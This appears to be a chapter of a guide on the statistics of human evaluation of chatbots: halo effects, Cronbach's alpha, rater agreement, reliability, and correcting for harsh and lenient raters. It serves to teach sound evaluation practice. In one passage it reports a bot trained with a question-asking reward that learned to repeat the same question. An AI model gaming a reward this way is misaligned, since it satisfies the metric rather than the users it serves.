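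The researchers separated the rating tasks and also stopped showing workers who rated naturalness the data that the text was supposed to express, so this may not be only a halo effect disappearing. Meanwhile, the correlation between informativeness and quality rose from 0.00 to 0.54. Workers saw the data for both items, and when asked about quality alone, they may have mainly checked whether the information was right.

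The agreement figures are better evidence of a halo. In the joint task, the intraclass correlations between workers were only 0.07 for naturalness and 0.02 for quality, so workers hardly agreed on which texts were natural or good. But the two items still correlated at 0.54. Real differences between the texts would have made workers agree more, so most of this correlation must have come from the workers. Some of it may again come from differences in how harshly they rate.

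*Evaluating the State-of-the-Art of End-to-End Natural Language Generation* (2019) later used separate tasks to compare 21 systems. However, a low correlation does not by itself show that two items measure different things, because random answers also correlate weakly. In *RankME*'s separate tasks, agreement on naturalness was still only 0.12 on the six-point scale.

Separate tasks are harder to arrange for live chats because only one person takes part in each chat. A team could give each worker one randomly chosen item, but a five-item questionnaire would then need five times as many chats to get the same number of answers per item. Having outside readers rate a sample of the transcripts is cheaper.

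### Which items add something about quality?

In *Don't Forget Your ABC's*, the students who had chatted with the bots rated the quality of each conversation, and the researchers predicted those ratings from outside readers' scores on the separate dimensions. Because different people gave the two sets of ratings, one person's general impression could not explain a correlation between them. Emotional understanding, relevance and consistency were clearly related to quality, while informativeness was a poor predictor.

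An item that seems unimportant in one study may still matter for other bots. Finch and Choi found no clear effect of emotional understanding or consistency on quality, because their bot's scores on both hardly varied.

*Don't Forget Your ABC's* then tested whether each item adds anything to the others. It predicted quality from all the items together, then removed them one at a time, each time choosing the item whose removal worsened the prediction least. As an invented example, relevance alone might explain 15% of the variation in quality and consistency alone 12%, but both together only 16%. Consistency would then add one percentage point to what relevance explains.

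Scores for whole chats overlapped a lot, while scores and behaviour labels for single messages were more distinct. This may be partly because raters answered all eight whole-chat items in one task but scored each message-level item in a separate task. Separating the items could by itself have reduced the halo effect.

### Cronbach's alpha

When several items are supposed to measure one quality, researchers often report Cronbach's alpha, which rises with the number of items and with how strongly they correlate. For k items,

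α = k / (k − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total)

The variance is the square of the standard deviation. If the items are unrelated, the variance of the total is the sum of the item variances, and alpha is 0. If they rise and fall together, the total varies much more and alpha approaches 1.

In this invented example, workers rate four conversations on three items about competence.

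| Conversation | Skilled | Talented | Capable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 7 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 11 |
| 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 15 |
| 4 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 15 |
| Variance | 2 | 1 | 2 | 11 |

Alpha is 3/2 × (1 − 5/11), or 0.82. Researchers often treat 0.7 or more as acceptable, so this team could reasonably add the three items into one competence score, but it couldn't also present them as three separate findings. A paper that reports an alpha of 0.95 for fluency, empathy and relatedness has the same problem if it then discusses each as a separate quality.

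A fairly high alpha doesn't prove that the items measure only one quality. Suppose a questionnaire has five items on language and five on warmth, with correlations of 0.6 between items in the same group and zero between items in different groups. If the items have equal variances, alpha for all ten is still 0.78. Similarly, in the neural.chat averages for the 12 bots, the five items have an alpha of 0.76, although fluency and diversity are nearly unrelated.

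A high alpha can also come from a halo effect instead of a real quality. If Ana gives every item the same score because she liked the bot, she raises alpha.

### Factor analysis

Factor analysis finds groups of items that rise and fall together and attributes each group to an unobserved quality, called a factor. Each item has a loading on each factor, which shows how closely the item follows that factor. If "fluent" and "grammatical" have loadings of 0.8 and 0.7 on one factor and nothing else connects them, their correlation should be 0.8 × 0.7, or 0.56. The method finds the loadings that best reproduce all the correlations.

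Exploratory factor analysis derives groups of items from the data. In confirmatory factor analysis, researchers specify the groups in advance and test how well they fit the data. In both cases, people name the factors. A single factor behind all the items could be "conversation quality", but it could just as well be a halo effect, where a rater's overall impression influences every rating.

Kurata, Saeki and colleagues (2025), in *Development and Validation of Engagement and Rapport Scales for Evaluating User Experience*, used alpha and confirmatory factor analysis to test an engagement scale and a rapport scale, both based on psychological theory and research on language learning. Seventy-four Japanese learners of English did role plays and discussions with human tutors and with a dialogue agent, and rated each conversation afterwards.

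The scores differed between the tutors and the agent, which shows that the scales respond to something that matters to learners. But a single question about enjoyment might have produced the same difference, so the comparison doesn't show that engagement and rapport are separate. The sample of 74 people is also small for factor analysis, and language practice isn't quite free conversation.

*FineD-Eval* (2022) used a simpler method to group the dimensions in FED, a set of dialogues that five judges each rated on 11 dimensions. Correlations between the dimensions ranged from 0.38 to 0.88. The researchers left out the overall rating and sorted the other ten dimensions into six groups, treating a dimension as separate if all its correlations with the others were below 0.75. A different cut-off could have produced a different number of groups.

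In *Back to Principles*, Zhang, Sedoc and Levina (2024) started from theory instead. They matched existing dimensions to concepts from linguistics, used ratings to group the dimensions within the limits set by those concepts, and picked the most representative dimensions for each concept.

The DSTC12 competition took its dimensions, including the near-synonyms skill, talent and capability, from their work. Mendonça and colleagues don't report how the students' answers to these items correlate, but they released the data, so other researchers can check. The result would be weak evidence about people in general, since only six students took part in the test set's 120 conversations.

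### Language models also mix up dimensions

In *Inter-dimension Dependence for Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text* (August 2026), Li and Chaturvedi tested whether LLM judges can score one dimension without being influenced by the others. To test relevance, for example, they split the texts into one half where people's relevance scores were similar to their scores on the other dimensions and another half where they were very different. They made the split separately at each level of relevance so that both halves had the same spread of relevance scores.

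A judge that considers only relevance should be about equally accurate in both halves, while one that follows its general impression will do worse in the second, where that impression is misleading. The researchers measure this with CorrGap, the difference between the judge's correlations with human ratings in the two halves, given here in hundredths.

One of their four datasets was Topical-Chat, with 360 replies rated on four dimensions. The average gap there ranged from 9 to 19 points, depending on the model and the method of judging. With so few replies, chance alone would produce a gap of about 5 points, so the smaller gaps are weak evidence. But every judge had a significant gap on at least one dimension in at least one dataset, and accuracy was always lower in the half where a general impression misleads.

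On Topical-Chat, the gap rose slightly when the judge was told to ignore the other dimensions, for all three models tested this way. It also rose when they scored all the dimensions at once. Removing remarks about other dimensions from the judge's written reasoning before it gave a score reduced the gap by only 0.6 to 1.6 points. None of the judges was among the strongest models of 2026, so stronger ones may have less trouble.

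Li and Chaturvedi also checked whether the human scores could be the cause. Raters agreed with each other about equally well in both halves, which the researchers take as a sign that the dimensions influenced each other less in human ratings. This is stronger evidence against halo effects that differ from person to person than against a shared one, because people who are all influenced in the same way still agree.

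A metric can seem to measure a quality that it doesn't. In *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment*, language models that gave only an overall score sometimes predicted people's scores for a particular aspect better than models asked about that aspect. Before calling a metric a measure of empathy, a team should therefore check that it predicts empathy ratings better than an overall score does.

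### What a total hides

Saleh, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Open-Domain Dialog*, had Mechanical Turk workers chat with six bots on neural.chat and rate them on four seven-point items. The paper ranks the bots by the sum of their four average ratings. The basic model, VHRED, was trained on Reddit conversations. REINFORCE and VHRL were versions of it trained further with rewards for five things, such as positive messages and less repetition. REINFORCE applied the rewards to single words, while VHRL also applied them to whole messages.

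| Bot | Quality | Fluency | Diversity | Contingency | Total | Total without diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VHRL | 2.91 | 4.65 | 4.26 | 2.67 | 14.49 | 10.23 |
| VHRED | 2.84 | 4.53 | 4.43 | 2.47 | 14.27 | 9.84 |
| REINFORCE | 2.89 | 4.47 | 3.67 | 2.80 | 13.84 | 10.16 |

REINFORCE scores higher than VHRED on quality and contingency but lower in total, mainly because it is 0.76 points behind on diversity. It would rank higher if the diversity item were dropped or given less than about 0.42 times the weight of each other item. The ranking therefore depends on which items are included and how they are weighted, and a developer can't determine from the ratings how much diversity should count.

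Saleh and colleagues write that REINFORCE made the bot's language less toxic and more positive but slightly reduced overall conversation quality. Their total score did fall, but the item called "quality" rose slightly, from 2.84 to 2.89. They give no error bars for these averages. If each bot had 100 ratings with a standard deviation of 1.5, the standard error of a difference would be about 0.21. The two bots would then be tied on quality, and only the difference in diversity would be clearly larger than expected by chance.

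Totals can also be hard to check. In a second comparison, Saleh and colleagues trained ten bots, each with one of the five rewards. The printed totals are 1.2 to 1.6 points lower than the sums of the four printed averages, and the paper doesn't explain why. The difference changes the order of the two bots rewarded for positive sentiment. REINFORCE leads by 12.43 to 12.28 in the printed totals, but VHRL leads by 13.84 to 13.68 when the four averages are added up.

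The separate averages are more useful for finding faults. When Saleh and colleagues rewarded REINFORCE for asking questions, it learned to repeat the same one. Its fluency score was an ordinary 4.08, but its diversity score of 2.45 and its quality score were both the lowest among the ten chatbots. People also had longer chats with it than with any of the others, so chat length, which the researchers used as a sign of engagement, would have been misleading on its own.

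### When to report a total, a profile or one overall score

A team choosing which version of a bot to release should ask workers directly how good the conversation was, and name that item as the main result before collecting any ratings. The people who had the conversation then decide how much each separate quality counts.

A total makes sense when the team wrote the items to measure one quality and a pilot study shows that they correlate well. The three competence items are an example. If the items measure different qualities, a total makes sense only if the team can justify the weights and fixes them in advance. The team should then recalculate the ranking with each item left out in turn. If two bots change places, as VHRED and REINFORCE do, the total isn't enough to tell which is better.

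A profile, which reports each item separately, suits developers who want to know what to fix. The team should have different people rate different items for a sample of transcripts before treating the profile's entries as separate findings. Testing several items also makes a false positive more likely. With five independent items and a threshold of 0.05 for each, two equally good bots will differ significantly on at least one item 23% of the time. A surprising difference on one item is therefore a reason to collect new ratings for that item.

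## How far raters agree, and how scores are corrected for harsh and lenient raters

Ana and Ben each rate the same ten transcripts as bad, okay or good, and they agree on six. Some of that agreement is luck, because two people rating at random would also match sometimes. Researchers therefore measure agreement with coefficients that correct for chance.

### Kappa, alpha and the intraclass correlation

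| | Ben: bad | Ben: okay | Ben: good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana: bad | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Ana: okay | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Ana: good | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Cohen's kappa compares two raters:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Ana and Ben each used "bad" three times, "okay" four times and "good" three times. If they had assigned these ratings at random, they would have agreed on 0.3² + 0.4² + 0.3², or 34%, of the transcripts on average. Kappa is therefore (0.60 − 0.34) / (1 − 0.34), or 0.39.

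Plain kappa doesn't suit ordered scores, because it counts a mismatch between "okay" and "good" as much as one between "bad" and "good". Weighted kappa counts larger mismatches more, usually by the square of the number of steps between the two scores. Ana and Ben's four mismatches are each one step apart, so the squared distance averages 0.4 across all ten pairs of scores. Random ratings would give 1.2, so weighted kappa is 1 − 0.4/1.2, or 0.67.

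The choice of weighting affects kappa on real ratings too. *ProactBench* (2026), a test of whether AI assistants usefully go beyond what the user asked for, compares 258 human ratings on a three-step scale with a language model's. Kappa is 0.50 with squared-distance weights and 0.34 in what seems to be the unweighted version.

Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of raters and with missing ratings, so it suits crowdsourcing, where each worker sees only some of the transcripts.

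α = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

The chance value comes from pairing all the scores at random, regardless of who gave them. Researchers also choose how to measure the distance between two scores. Squared differences treat each step on the scale as equally wide, while an ordinal distance uses only the order of the scores. With squared differences, Ana and Ben have an alpha of 0.68.

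The intraclass correlation is the share of the variance in scores that comes from differences between conversations. Suppose these differences contribute 0.4 to the variance, rater severity 0.3 and everything else 1.3. The intraclass correlation for agreement is then 0.4/2.0, or 0.20. The consistency version leaves severity out of the total, which gives 0.4/1.7, or 0.24. Both versions treat the steps of the rating scale as numbers and are most useful when several people rate the same conversations and the team plans to average their scores.

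| Coefficient | Raters | Suits ordered scores? |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | Two | Only with weights |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Any number, with gaps | Yes, with an ordinal distance |
| Intraclass correlation | Usually several who rate the same conversations | Yes, if the steps can count as numbers |

All of these coefficients can be low simply because nearly all chats get the same rating. If two raters each find a language fault in five of 100 chats, with no chat in common, they agree on 90% of the chats. They would be expected to agree on 90.5% by chance, so kappa is slightly negative. A low coefficient for the fluency of a modern chatbot may mean only that nearly every chat was fluent.

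A team can calculate agreement on live chats only by having other people read the transcripts, and these readers may judge a chat differently from someone who was in it.

### Steady averages from noisy raters

The average of many ratings can be reliable even when single ratings are not. For example, *A reproduction study of methods for evaluating dialogue system output* (Braggaar, Tomas and colleagues, 2022) repeated Santhanam and Shaikh's comparison of rating formats with about 40 Prolific workers per format. The 42 workers who rated readability on a 1–6 Likert item had an intraclass correlation of 0.90. The correlation was 0.88 for the 33 faster workers alone and 0.68 for the 9 slower ones.

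Braggaar and colleagues report, as Santhanam and Shaikh did, that faster workers were more reliable. But their reliability coefficients appear to describe the average of each group, and an average of nine slower workers is noisier than an average of 33 faster ones. The Spearman–Brown formula, R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r), applies to raters as well as items, where R is the reliability of the average of k raters and r is the reliability of a single rater. Solving for r gives R / (k − (k − 1)R). For readability, this is 0.18 for all 42 workers, 0.18 for the faster ones and 0.19 for the slower ones, so group size explains the whole difference.

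The table shows how reliable the average rating from a larger group is when single-rater reliability is 0.18. The last column gives the highest correlation that an automatic metric could reach with that average.

| Raters per reply | Reliability of the average | Highest possible correlation for a metric |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 0.52 | 0.72 |
| 10 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| 20 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
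| 40 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 100 | 0.96 | 0.98 |

The same arithmetic applies to a bot's average score over many conversations. Ji and colleagues found a correlation of 0.97 between two runs with roughly 100 conversations per bot, which requires a reliability of only about 0.24 for a single conversation's score.

The last column of the table follows from the attenuation formula:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the ratings × reliability of the metric)

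A metric that always gives the same text the same score has a reliability of 1. If it correlates at 0.30 with single raters whose reliability is 0.18, its estimated correlation with the average of infinitely many raters is 0.30 divided by the square root of 0.18, or about 0.71. Researchers should therefore check how many people rated each reply before dismissing a metric for a correlation of 0.30.

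This correction can also overstate how well a metric matches human ratings. It assumes that errors in the ratings are unrelated to errors in the metric. If raters and the metric both favour long replies, the observed correlation is already too high, and dividing by 0.42 raises it further. An observed correlation of 0.50 would become 1.18, which is impossible and would show that the reliability estimate or the assumption was wrong.

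High reliability within one study doesn't guarantee that a new study will give the same scores. Braggaar and colleagues repeated a study by Santhanam and Shaikh in which raters judged readability against a fixed reference. These ratings had a reliability of 0.95 in the original and 0.89 in the repeat, which would allow a correlation of up to 0.92 between the two sets of average scores. The actual correlation was 0.39. With Likert items, it was 0.64.

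In the repeat study, Likert items also went from the least reliable format to roughly the most reliable, with reliabilities of 0.90 for readability and 0.94 for coherence. The correlation between readability and coherence ratings made against the fixed reference fell from 0.79 to 0.06, so there is now little support for the suspicion that the reference number makes raters merge the two qualities. It is hard to say which study's results are more accurate, because the two used different platforms and Braggaar and colleagues could not reconstruct how the original team had transformed its data. But the original study alone is no longer a good reason to choose a fixed reference over a Likert item.

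### Developers, students and crowdworkers

Averaging cancels out differences between individual raters, but not between the kind of people a team hires and the kind who will use the bot. Finch, Finch and Choi (2023) tested this in *Exploring the Impact of Human Evaluator Group on Chat-Oriented Dialogue Evaluation*, using the chats from *Don't Forget Your ABC's*. The 46 students who took part in those chats had already rated them, as had 32 crowdworkers at Surge HQ. The researchers added ratings from eight students who only read the chats and three developers who had worked on another chatbot.

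The table gives Krippendorff's alpha for ratings of overall quality from 1 to 5. Entries on the diagonal compare members of the same group.

| | Students who chatted | Outside students | Crowdworkers | Developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students who chatted | – | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.34 |
| Outside students | | 0.46 | 0.27 | 0.51 |
| Crowdworkers | | | 0.29 | 0.33 |
| Developers | | | | 0.61 |

Crowdworkers agreed only slightly more with each other (0.29) than with students (0.23 or 0.27), so most of the disagreement was between individuals rather than between these two groups. The developers agreed much more with each other, but there were only three, all from the same project, and only 25 chats had ratings from two of them.

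Finch and colleagues compared how large a gap each group saw between two bots, measured in standard deviations. With Likert ratings, the students and crowdworkers rarely differed by more than 0.2. With about 100 chats per bot, chance would typically produce a difference of around 0.15, so these two groups gave nearly interchangeable results. The developers often differed from the others by more than 0.4 because they saw larger gaps between the bots. They may have been better at noticing faults or used the ends of the scale more.

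Comparisons of two chats varied more between rater groups than Likert ratings did. Finch and colleagues therefore recommend Likert ratings and advise against using developers to find out what ordinary people think. On consistency and informativeness, which leave less room for personal feelings, the two groups of non-developer outside readers gave the most similar ratings. This supports using outsiders for factual questions about a chat and participants for questions about enjoyment.

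Older results differ on whether separate groups of raters agree. Finch and colleagues cite work on the Alexa Prize in which users' average ratings of 15 bots correlated at 0.93 with ratings by Amazon employees. But *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level* (2021) examines a set of rated summaries in which experts and Mechanical Turk workers agreed little, even on the average scores of whole systems. More ratings from the same crowd would not have removed that difference.

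### Users who rate their own chats

At the end of a chat with an Alexa Prize bot, users rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to talk to it again. *Beyond User Self-Reported Likert Scale Ratings* (Liang, Zou and Yu, 2020) studied 3,608 of these spoken chats, all about films, with the bot that won in 2018. Users gave 44% of the chats a 5 and only 11% a 1. An expert read 50 of the chats that got a 5 and would have given 27 of them a 4 or less.

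The researchers also had two people with experience of such systems pick the better chat in each of about 400 pairs. In roughly a third of the pairs, users had rated the other chat higher. The disagreement depended on how far apart the users' ratings of the two chats were.

| Difference between the users' ratings | Pairs in which the experts preferred the lower-rated chat |
|---|---|
| 1 point | 45% |
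| 2 points | 38% |
| 3 points | 22% |
| 4 points | 16% |

A one-point difference between two users' ratings is almost no help in predicting which chat an expert would prefer, because a 4 from a strict user may indicate a better chat than a 5 from a generous one.

Liang and colleagues describe the users' ratings as extremely noisy. That is fair if the aim is to find individual bad conversations, but the experts are not necessarily right when they disagree with a user. The experts agreed well with each other (a kappa of 0.83, after which the researchers dropped the pairs marked "cannot tell"), which shows that they had similar criteria. But the users knew what they had wanted from the chat and whether they had enjoyed it. Someone who loved hearing trivia about a favourite film could honestly give a 5 to a conversation that looks clumsy in a transcript.

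### Age, ethnicity and politics

HUMAINE, a comparison of 28 models by Petrova and colleagues at Prolific, is the largest recent study of demographic differences. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups.

Some of this movement is chance, since many of the lower-ranked models were too close to separate. But every demographic group contributed a similar number of comparisons (between 1,848 and 2,636), so chance should affect all three figures about equally and can't explain why age mattered about twice as much as the other two.

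Older participants also chose ties more often. For the overall winner, the share of ties rose from 9.7% among those aged 18 to 34 to 12.5% among those over 55. For how well the models did the task, it rose from 32% to 39%. Older participants may have seen less difference between the models or wanted a larger difference before naming a winner.

*HumT DumT* (2025), by contrast, found that people generally preferred slightly less human-like language, except in greetings, and that this preference did not differ significantly by race, gender, age or experience with language models. The two results are compatible, because age groups could agree about a human-like tone and still disagree about length, detail or humour. The non-significant result also doesn't rule out a small difference.

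HUMAINE covers only the United States and Britain. Its conversations were mostly requests for information, so its rankings can't show how age affects ratings of small talk, but a team that recruits mainly young workers has good reason to check for an effect.

### Repeating evaluations with new raters

ReproNLP was a series of projects in which laboratories repeated each other's human evaluations. The examples below come from *The 2024 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz and Thomson, 2024) and *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2025). None of them involves a chatbot, but the raters used similar scales.

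| What people judged | Scale and raters | What happened in the repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity of short texts | 1–7, 60 raters | All six means changed by less than 0.3 points; 12 of 15 pairs kept their order |
| Readability of questions about children's stories | 1–5, 5 raters | All three means fell by 0.6 to 0.9 points; the order stayed the same |
| Informativeness of meeting summaries | 1–5, 4 raters | One repeat correlated with the original at 0.99, another at 0.01 |
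| Whether restyled sentences kept their meaning | 0–100, 6 raters | The best of six systems came last, falling from 90 to 46 |

With four to six raters, the results depended heavily on who the raters were. In the study of meeting summaries, the reference summaries scored 4.7 originally, 4.6 in one repeat and 2.4 in the other. A team with only the 2.4 result would have concluded that the reference summaries were poor.

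Belz and colleagues measure how much scores change across repeats using a corrected coefficient of variation, which is roughly the standard deviation as a percentage of the mean. The coefficient was usually lower in studies with more raters. It averaged 16 for relative judgements, such as comparisons and rankings, and 23 for direct scores, although the studies differed in many other ways.

Part of that gap comes from the measure. If all the new raters are harsher, every direct score falls and the coefficient rises, even if the order doesn't change. That happened with the questions about children's stories, which had a middling coefficient of 26 and a perfect match in order. Harsher raters can't lower both sides of a comparison, because the rater must favour one text or call a tie. The result therefore doesn't contradict Finch and colleagues, who looked at differences between bots and found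 Likert ratings steadier.

Raters can differ in how readily they call ties. In a test of which of two texts was more fluent, the original participants called ties in 33% to 40% of comparisons, depending on the pair of systems. Dinkar, Abercrombie and Rieser repeated the test in *ReproHum #0927-03* and found ties in 19% to 23% of comparisons, while a second laboratory found 28% to 32%. The results of the two repeats were fairly similar to each other but not to the original.

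### Severity, use of the scale and taste

The table shows invented ratings from 1 to 7 by four people who all tried the same three bots.

| Rater | Bot A | Bot B | Bot C | Difference from Ana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 6 | 5 | 4 | – |
| Ben | 4 | 3 | 2 | Severity: every score is two points lower |
| Chloe | 7 | 5 | 3 | Use of the scale: the gaps are twice as large |
| Eva | 4 | 5 | 6 | Taste: the order is reversed |

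Ben and Chloe rank the bots in the same order as Ana, so a correction can align their scores with hers without changing that ranking. Aligning Eva's scores with Ana's would mean discarding Eva's opinion.

In real ratings, it is harder to tell how raters use the scale from what they think of the bots. Chloe may use bigger numbers for the same impression, or she may really see bigger differences. Ben may be strict, or he may dislike all chatbots, which would matter if many future users feel the same. Researchers can separate severity from taste only if raters score several of the same bots. To separate taste from random error, they also need each rater to chat with each bot more than once.

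### Z-scores by rater

The most common correction is to convert each rater's scores to z-scores. Researchers calculate the mean and standard deviation of all the rater's scores, subtract the mean from each score, and divide by the standard deviation. They then average these z-scores for each bot. Ana, Ben and Chloe all get z-scores of 1.22, 0 and −1.22 for bots A, B and C, while Eva gets −1.22, 0 and 1.22.

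*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024), a study of translation ratings, compares z-scores with milder corrections, such as rescaling each rater's scores so that all raters have the same mean. Z-scores remove differences between raters in both level and spread. In the study's ratings, errors add points, so harsh raters give larger numbers and dominate a raw average.

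Scores may need correcting for Ben's harshness if, for example, he and Ana each have four chats and he happens to get the better bot three times.

| | Bot A | Bot B |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 6 | 5, 6, 4 |
| Ben | 3, 4, 2 | 2 |
| Raw mean | 3.75 | 4.25 |

Bot B's raw average is half a point higher than Bot A's, although both raters on average scored Bot A one point higher. Subtracting each rater's mean from their scores and dividing by their standard deviation corrects this. Ana's mean is 5.25, Ben's is 2.75, and both have a standard deviation of 0.83. Ana's 6 for Bot A becomes (6 − 5.25) / 0.83, or 0.90, and Ben's three scores for it become 0.30, 1.51 and −0.90. Bot A's average is then 0.45 and Bot B's is −0.45, so Bot A ranks first, as it did for both raters.

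However, Bot A's corrected lead is 0.75 points, not 1. Ana's mean is low partly because she mostly talked to the weaker bot, and Ben's is high partly because he mostly talked to the stronger one. Subtracting each rater's mean therefore removes some of the real difference between the bots.

If Ana had talked only to Bot B and Ben only to Bot A, each bot's average z-score would be 0, and we couldn't tell from the data whether a bot was bad or its rater was harsh. No statistical method can separate the two without an outside assumption, so workers need to try overlapping sets of bots.

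Z-scores also work poorly when a worker gives few ratings. If a worker rates only two chats and scores them differently, the z-scores are always 1 and −1, whether the original scores were 7 and 1 or 6 and 5. If a worker gives only one rating, the z-score can't be calculated because there is no spread to divide by.

Scores clustered at the top of the scale cause a similar distortion. If a worker gives nine chats a 7 and one chat a 6, the mean is 6.9 and the standard deviation is 0.3. The 6 becomes a z-score of −3, so a one-point difference is treated as an extreme score. Subtracting the mean without dividing by the standard deviation is safer in such cases, though it doesn't correct for differences in how much of the scale workers use.

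When every rater scores every system, correcting for harsh and lenient raters usually changes little. In *ELQA* (Behzad, Schneider and colleagues, 2022), raters scored five sources' answers to questions about English. The raw averages and the z-scores ranked the sources in the same order on both criteria.

Raw and standardised rankings differed in *Audio-Based Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality* (2025), which had fewer judgements per system than the official evaluation of the same translations. A human reference translation, which should ideally have come first, came last both when raters only read the translations and when they also heard them. Standardising the scores did not help, because it can remove differences between raters but not a problem that affects most of them.

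### Estimating quality and severity together

In *Importance of Search and Evaluation Strategies in Neural Dialogue Modeling* (2018), Kulikov and Miller estimate the quality of the bots and the bias of the raters at the same time. Each observed score is the sum of three parts:

score = bot quality + rater bias + random error

The method is Bayesian, so it starts from assumptions about plausible values and updates them with the data. It initially assumes that a bot's quality is equally likely to be around any point on the 1–4 scale, and that rater bias and random error each follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A computer then draws many combinations of qualities and biases that fit the observed scores. The average of a bot's drawn qualities is its corrected score, and their spread measures the uncertainty.

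The starting assumption keeps the estimated bias of workers with few ratings close to 0. If the quality of the bots is known and a worker's scores are on average two points too low, the estimated bias is −1 after one rating, −1.6 after four and −1.8 after nine. This solves the problem that z-scores have with workers who give only one or two ratings.

Kulikov and Miller collected 201 chats from 41 Mechanical Turk workers. All the bots used the same trained model and differed only in how they searched for a reply. Greedy search always takes the most likely next word, beam search tracks several candidate replies at once, and iterative beam search repeats beam search to find more varied candidates. Some workers talked to a person instead.

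| Speaker | Raw mean | Corrected score and its uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy search | 2.56 | 2.30 ± 0.24 |
| Beam search | 2.67 | 2.70 ± 0.27 |
| Iterative beam search | 2.80 | 2.67 ± 0.23 |
| Person | 3.62 | 3.37 ± 0.22 |

Beam search and iterative beam search swap ranks after the correction, but the new gap of 0.03 is far smaller than the uncertainty, so they should be considered tied. Kulikov and Miller also conclude that greedy search is clearly worse than both. The overall scores support this only weakly, since a gap of 0.4 is not much larger than its uncertainty. The workers' marks for single exchanges are stronger evidence. After correction, 54% of the exchanges with greedy search were bad, compared with 27% and 32% for the other two.

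The method's results depend on how widely rater bias is assumed to vary. In the example with Ana and Ben, if rater bias and random error each have a standard deviation of 1, Bot A leads by only about 0.6 points. A three-point difference in severity between the two raters is unlikely under that assumption, so the method attributes part of Ben's harshness to the bot he mostly talked to.

| Method | Bot A's lead over Bot B |
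|---|---|
| Raw means | −0.5 points |
| Z-scores | 0.9 standard deviations, or 0.75 points |
| Bayesian estimate with an assumed bias spread of 1 | About 0.6 points |
| Comparison within each rater | 1 point |

In this example, the simple comparison within each rater is best because both raters used both bots and one was much harsher than the other. When dozens of workers each give only a few ratings, the Bayesian estimate will usually be steadier.

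A later study, *Multi-Turn Beam Search for Neural Dialogue Modeling* (Kulikov, Lee and Cho, 2019), collected 1,516 chats from 332 workers to compare 29 ways of searching for a reply. The average worker gave fewer than five ratings and so saw only a few of the search methods. The corrected scores had uncertainties of about 0.16 to 0.19 on a 0–3 scale. The best search method scored 1.98 and the ordinary one 1.67, but this gap is suggestive at best because it is the largest of several.

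### Mixed-effects models

A mixed-effects model has much the same structure, but it estimates how much raters vary from the data instead of fixing it in advance. Bots are "fixed effects", because the team wants to know about those particular bots. Raters are "random effects", a sample from a larger population of possible raters. A team can add other terms:

score = bot average + rater severity + rater's own liking for that bot + conversation topic + random error

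*With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) uses a model of this kind to calculate how many ratings a study needs. For each set of assumptions, it simulates 200 experiments and counts how many detect the real difference. Both the average score and the gap between systems can vary from worker to worker and from text to text.

That last part, which statisticians call a random slope, accounts for differences in taste. Suppose that 20 people each have ten chats with each bot, single scores have a random error of 1.5 points, and Bot A leads by half a point on average. If everyone has the same taste, the standard error of the lead is 0.15, and the result looks very certain. If people's preferences between the two bots vary with a standard deviation of 1 point, the correct standard error is 0.27, and the lead is less than twice that. A model without the random slope would still give a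 standard error of about 0.15. More chats with the same 20 people would barely help, because most of the uncertainty comes from which 20 people the team recruited.

The model needs enough raters to estimate how much they vary. With only three or four, the estimate can be badly wrong, so it is better to show each rater's results separately.

### Are the steps numbers?

Z-scores, Kulikov and Miller's method and ordinary mixed-effects models all treat a 1–5 rating as a number, so the step from 4 to 5 counts as much as the step from 2 to 3, even though the raters have only put the conversations in order. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* treats Likert ratings as normally distributed, which it calls "an imperfect assumption".

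An ordinal model allows the steps between the five answers to have different widths. It assumes that each rater's opinion lies somewhere on a continuous hidden scale and that cut points divide this scale into the five answers. The model estimates the cut points along with the quality of the bots.

In the invented example below, opinions about each bot follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The cut points are −2.5, −1.5, −0.5 and 0.5, so anyone whose opinion is above 0.5 chooses a 5.

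| | Bot C | Bot B | Bot A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden average | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Share of 5s | 31% | 69% | 93% |
| Mean rating | 3.93 | 4.62 | 4.93 |

The bots are equally far apart on the hidden scale, but the gap between their mean ratings shrinks from 0.69 to 0.31 near the top. An ordinal model can recover the equal gaps if opinions have this shape. But like any method, it can't distinguish two bots that everyone gives a 5.

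*Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of how researchers evaluate generated text, cites a count of 85 papers, 68 of which treated ordered ratings as numbers. It also cites work by Howcroft and Rieser showing that this makes tests less likely to detect real differences. Many of these studies are already small, since the median human evaluation covers 100 texts.

Readers understand means, and teams can compare them with those in earlier papers. An ordinal model also relies on assumptions, such as the shape of the hidden distribution, and its simplest version gives all raters the same cut points. Separate cut points for each rater would allow for raters using the scale differently, but estimating them would take many more ratings.

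The dispute often doesn't affect which bot wins, but it can. If Bot A gets two 4s and Bot B gets a 2 and a 5, Bot A has the higher mean, 4 against 3.5. But if a 5 is really worth 7, because raters save it for something special, Bot B leads by 4.5 to 4. A team can quickly check whether such a reversal is possible by comparing the bots' shares of 5s, then of 4s and 5s together, and so on down the scale. If one bot is ahead or level every time, its lead doesn't depend on how far apart the scale points are. If the order changes, the team should show the full distribution and try an ordinal model.

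### When the disagreement is about taste

None of the simpler corrections accounts for Eva, who sincerely prefers the bot that the others like least. Averaging her z-scores with theirs treats her preference as an error that more ratings will cancel out. That is harmless if the team wants to know what most people prefer, but it hides that the favourite disappoints some users.

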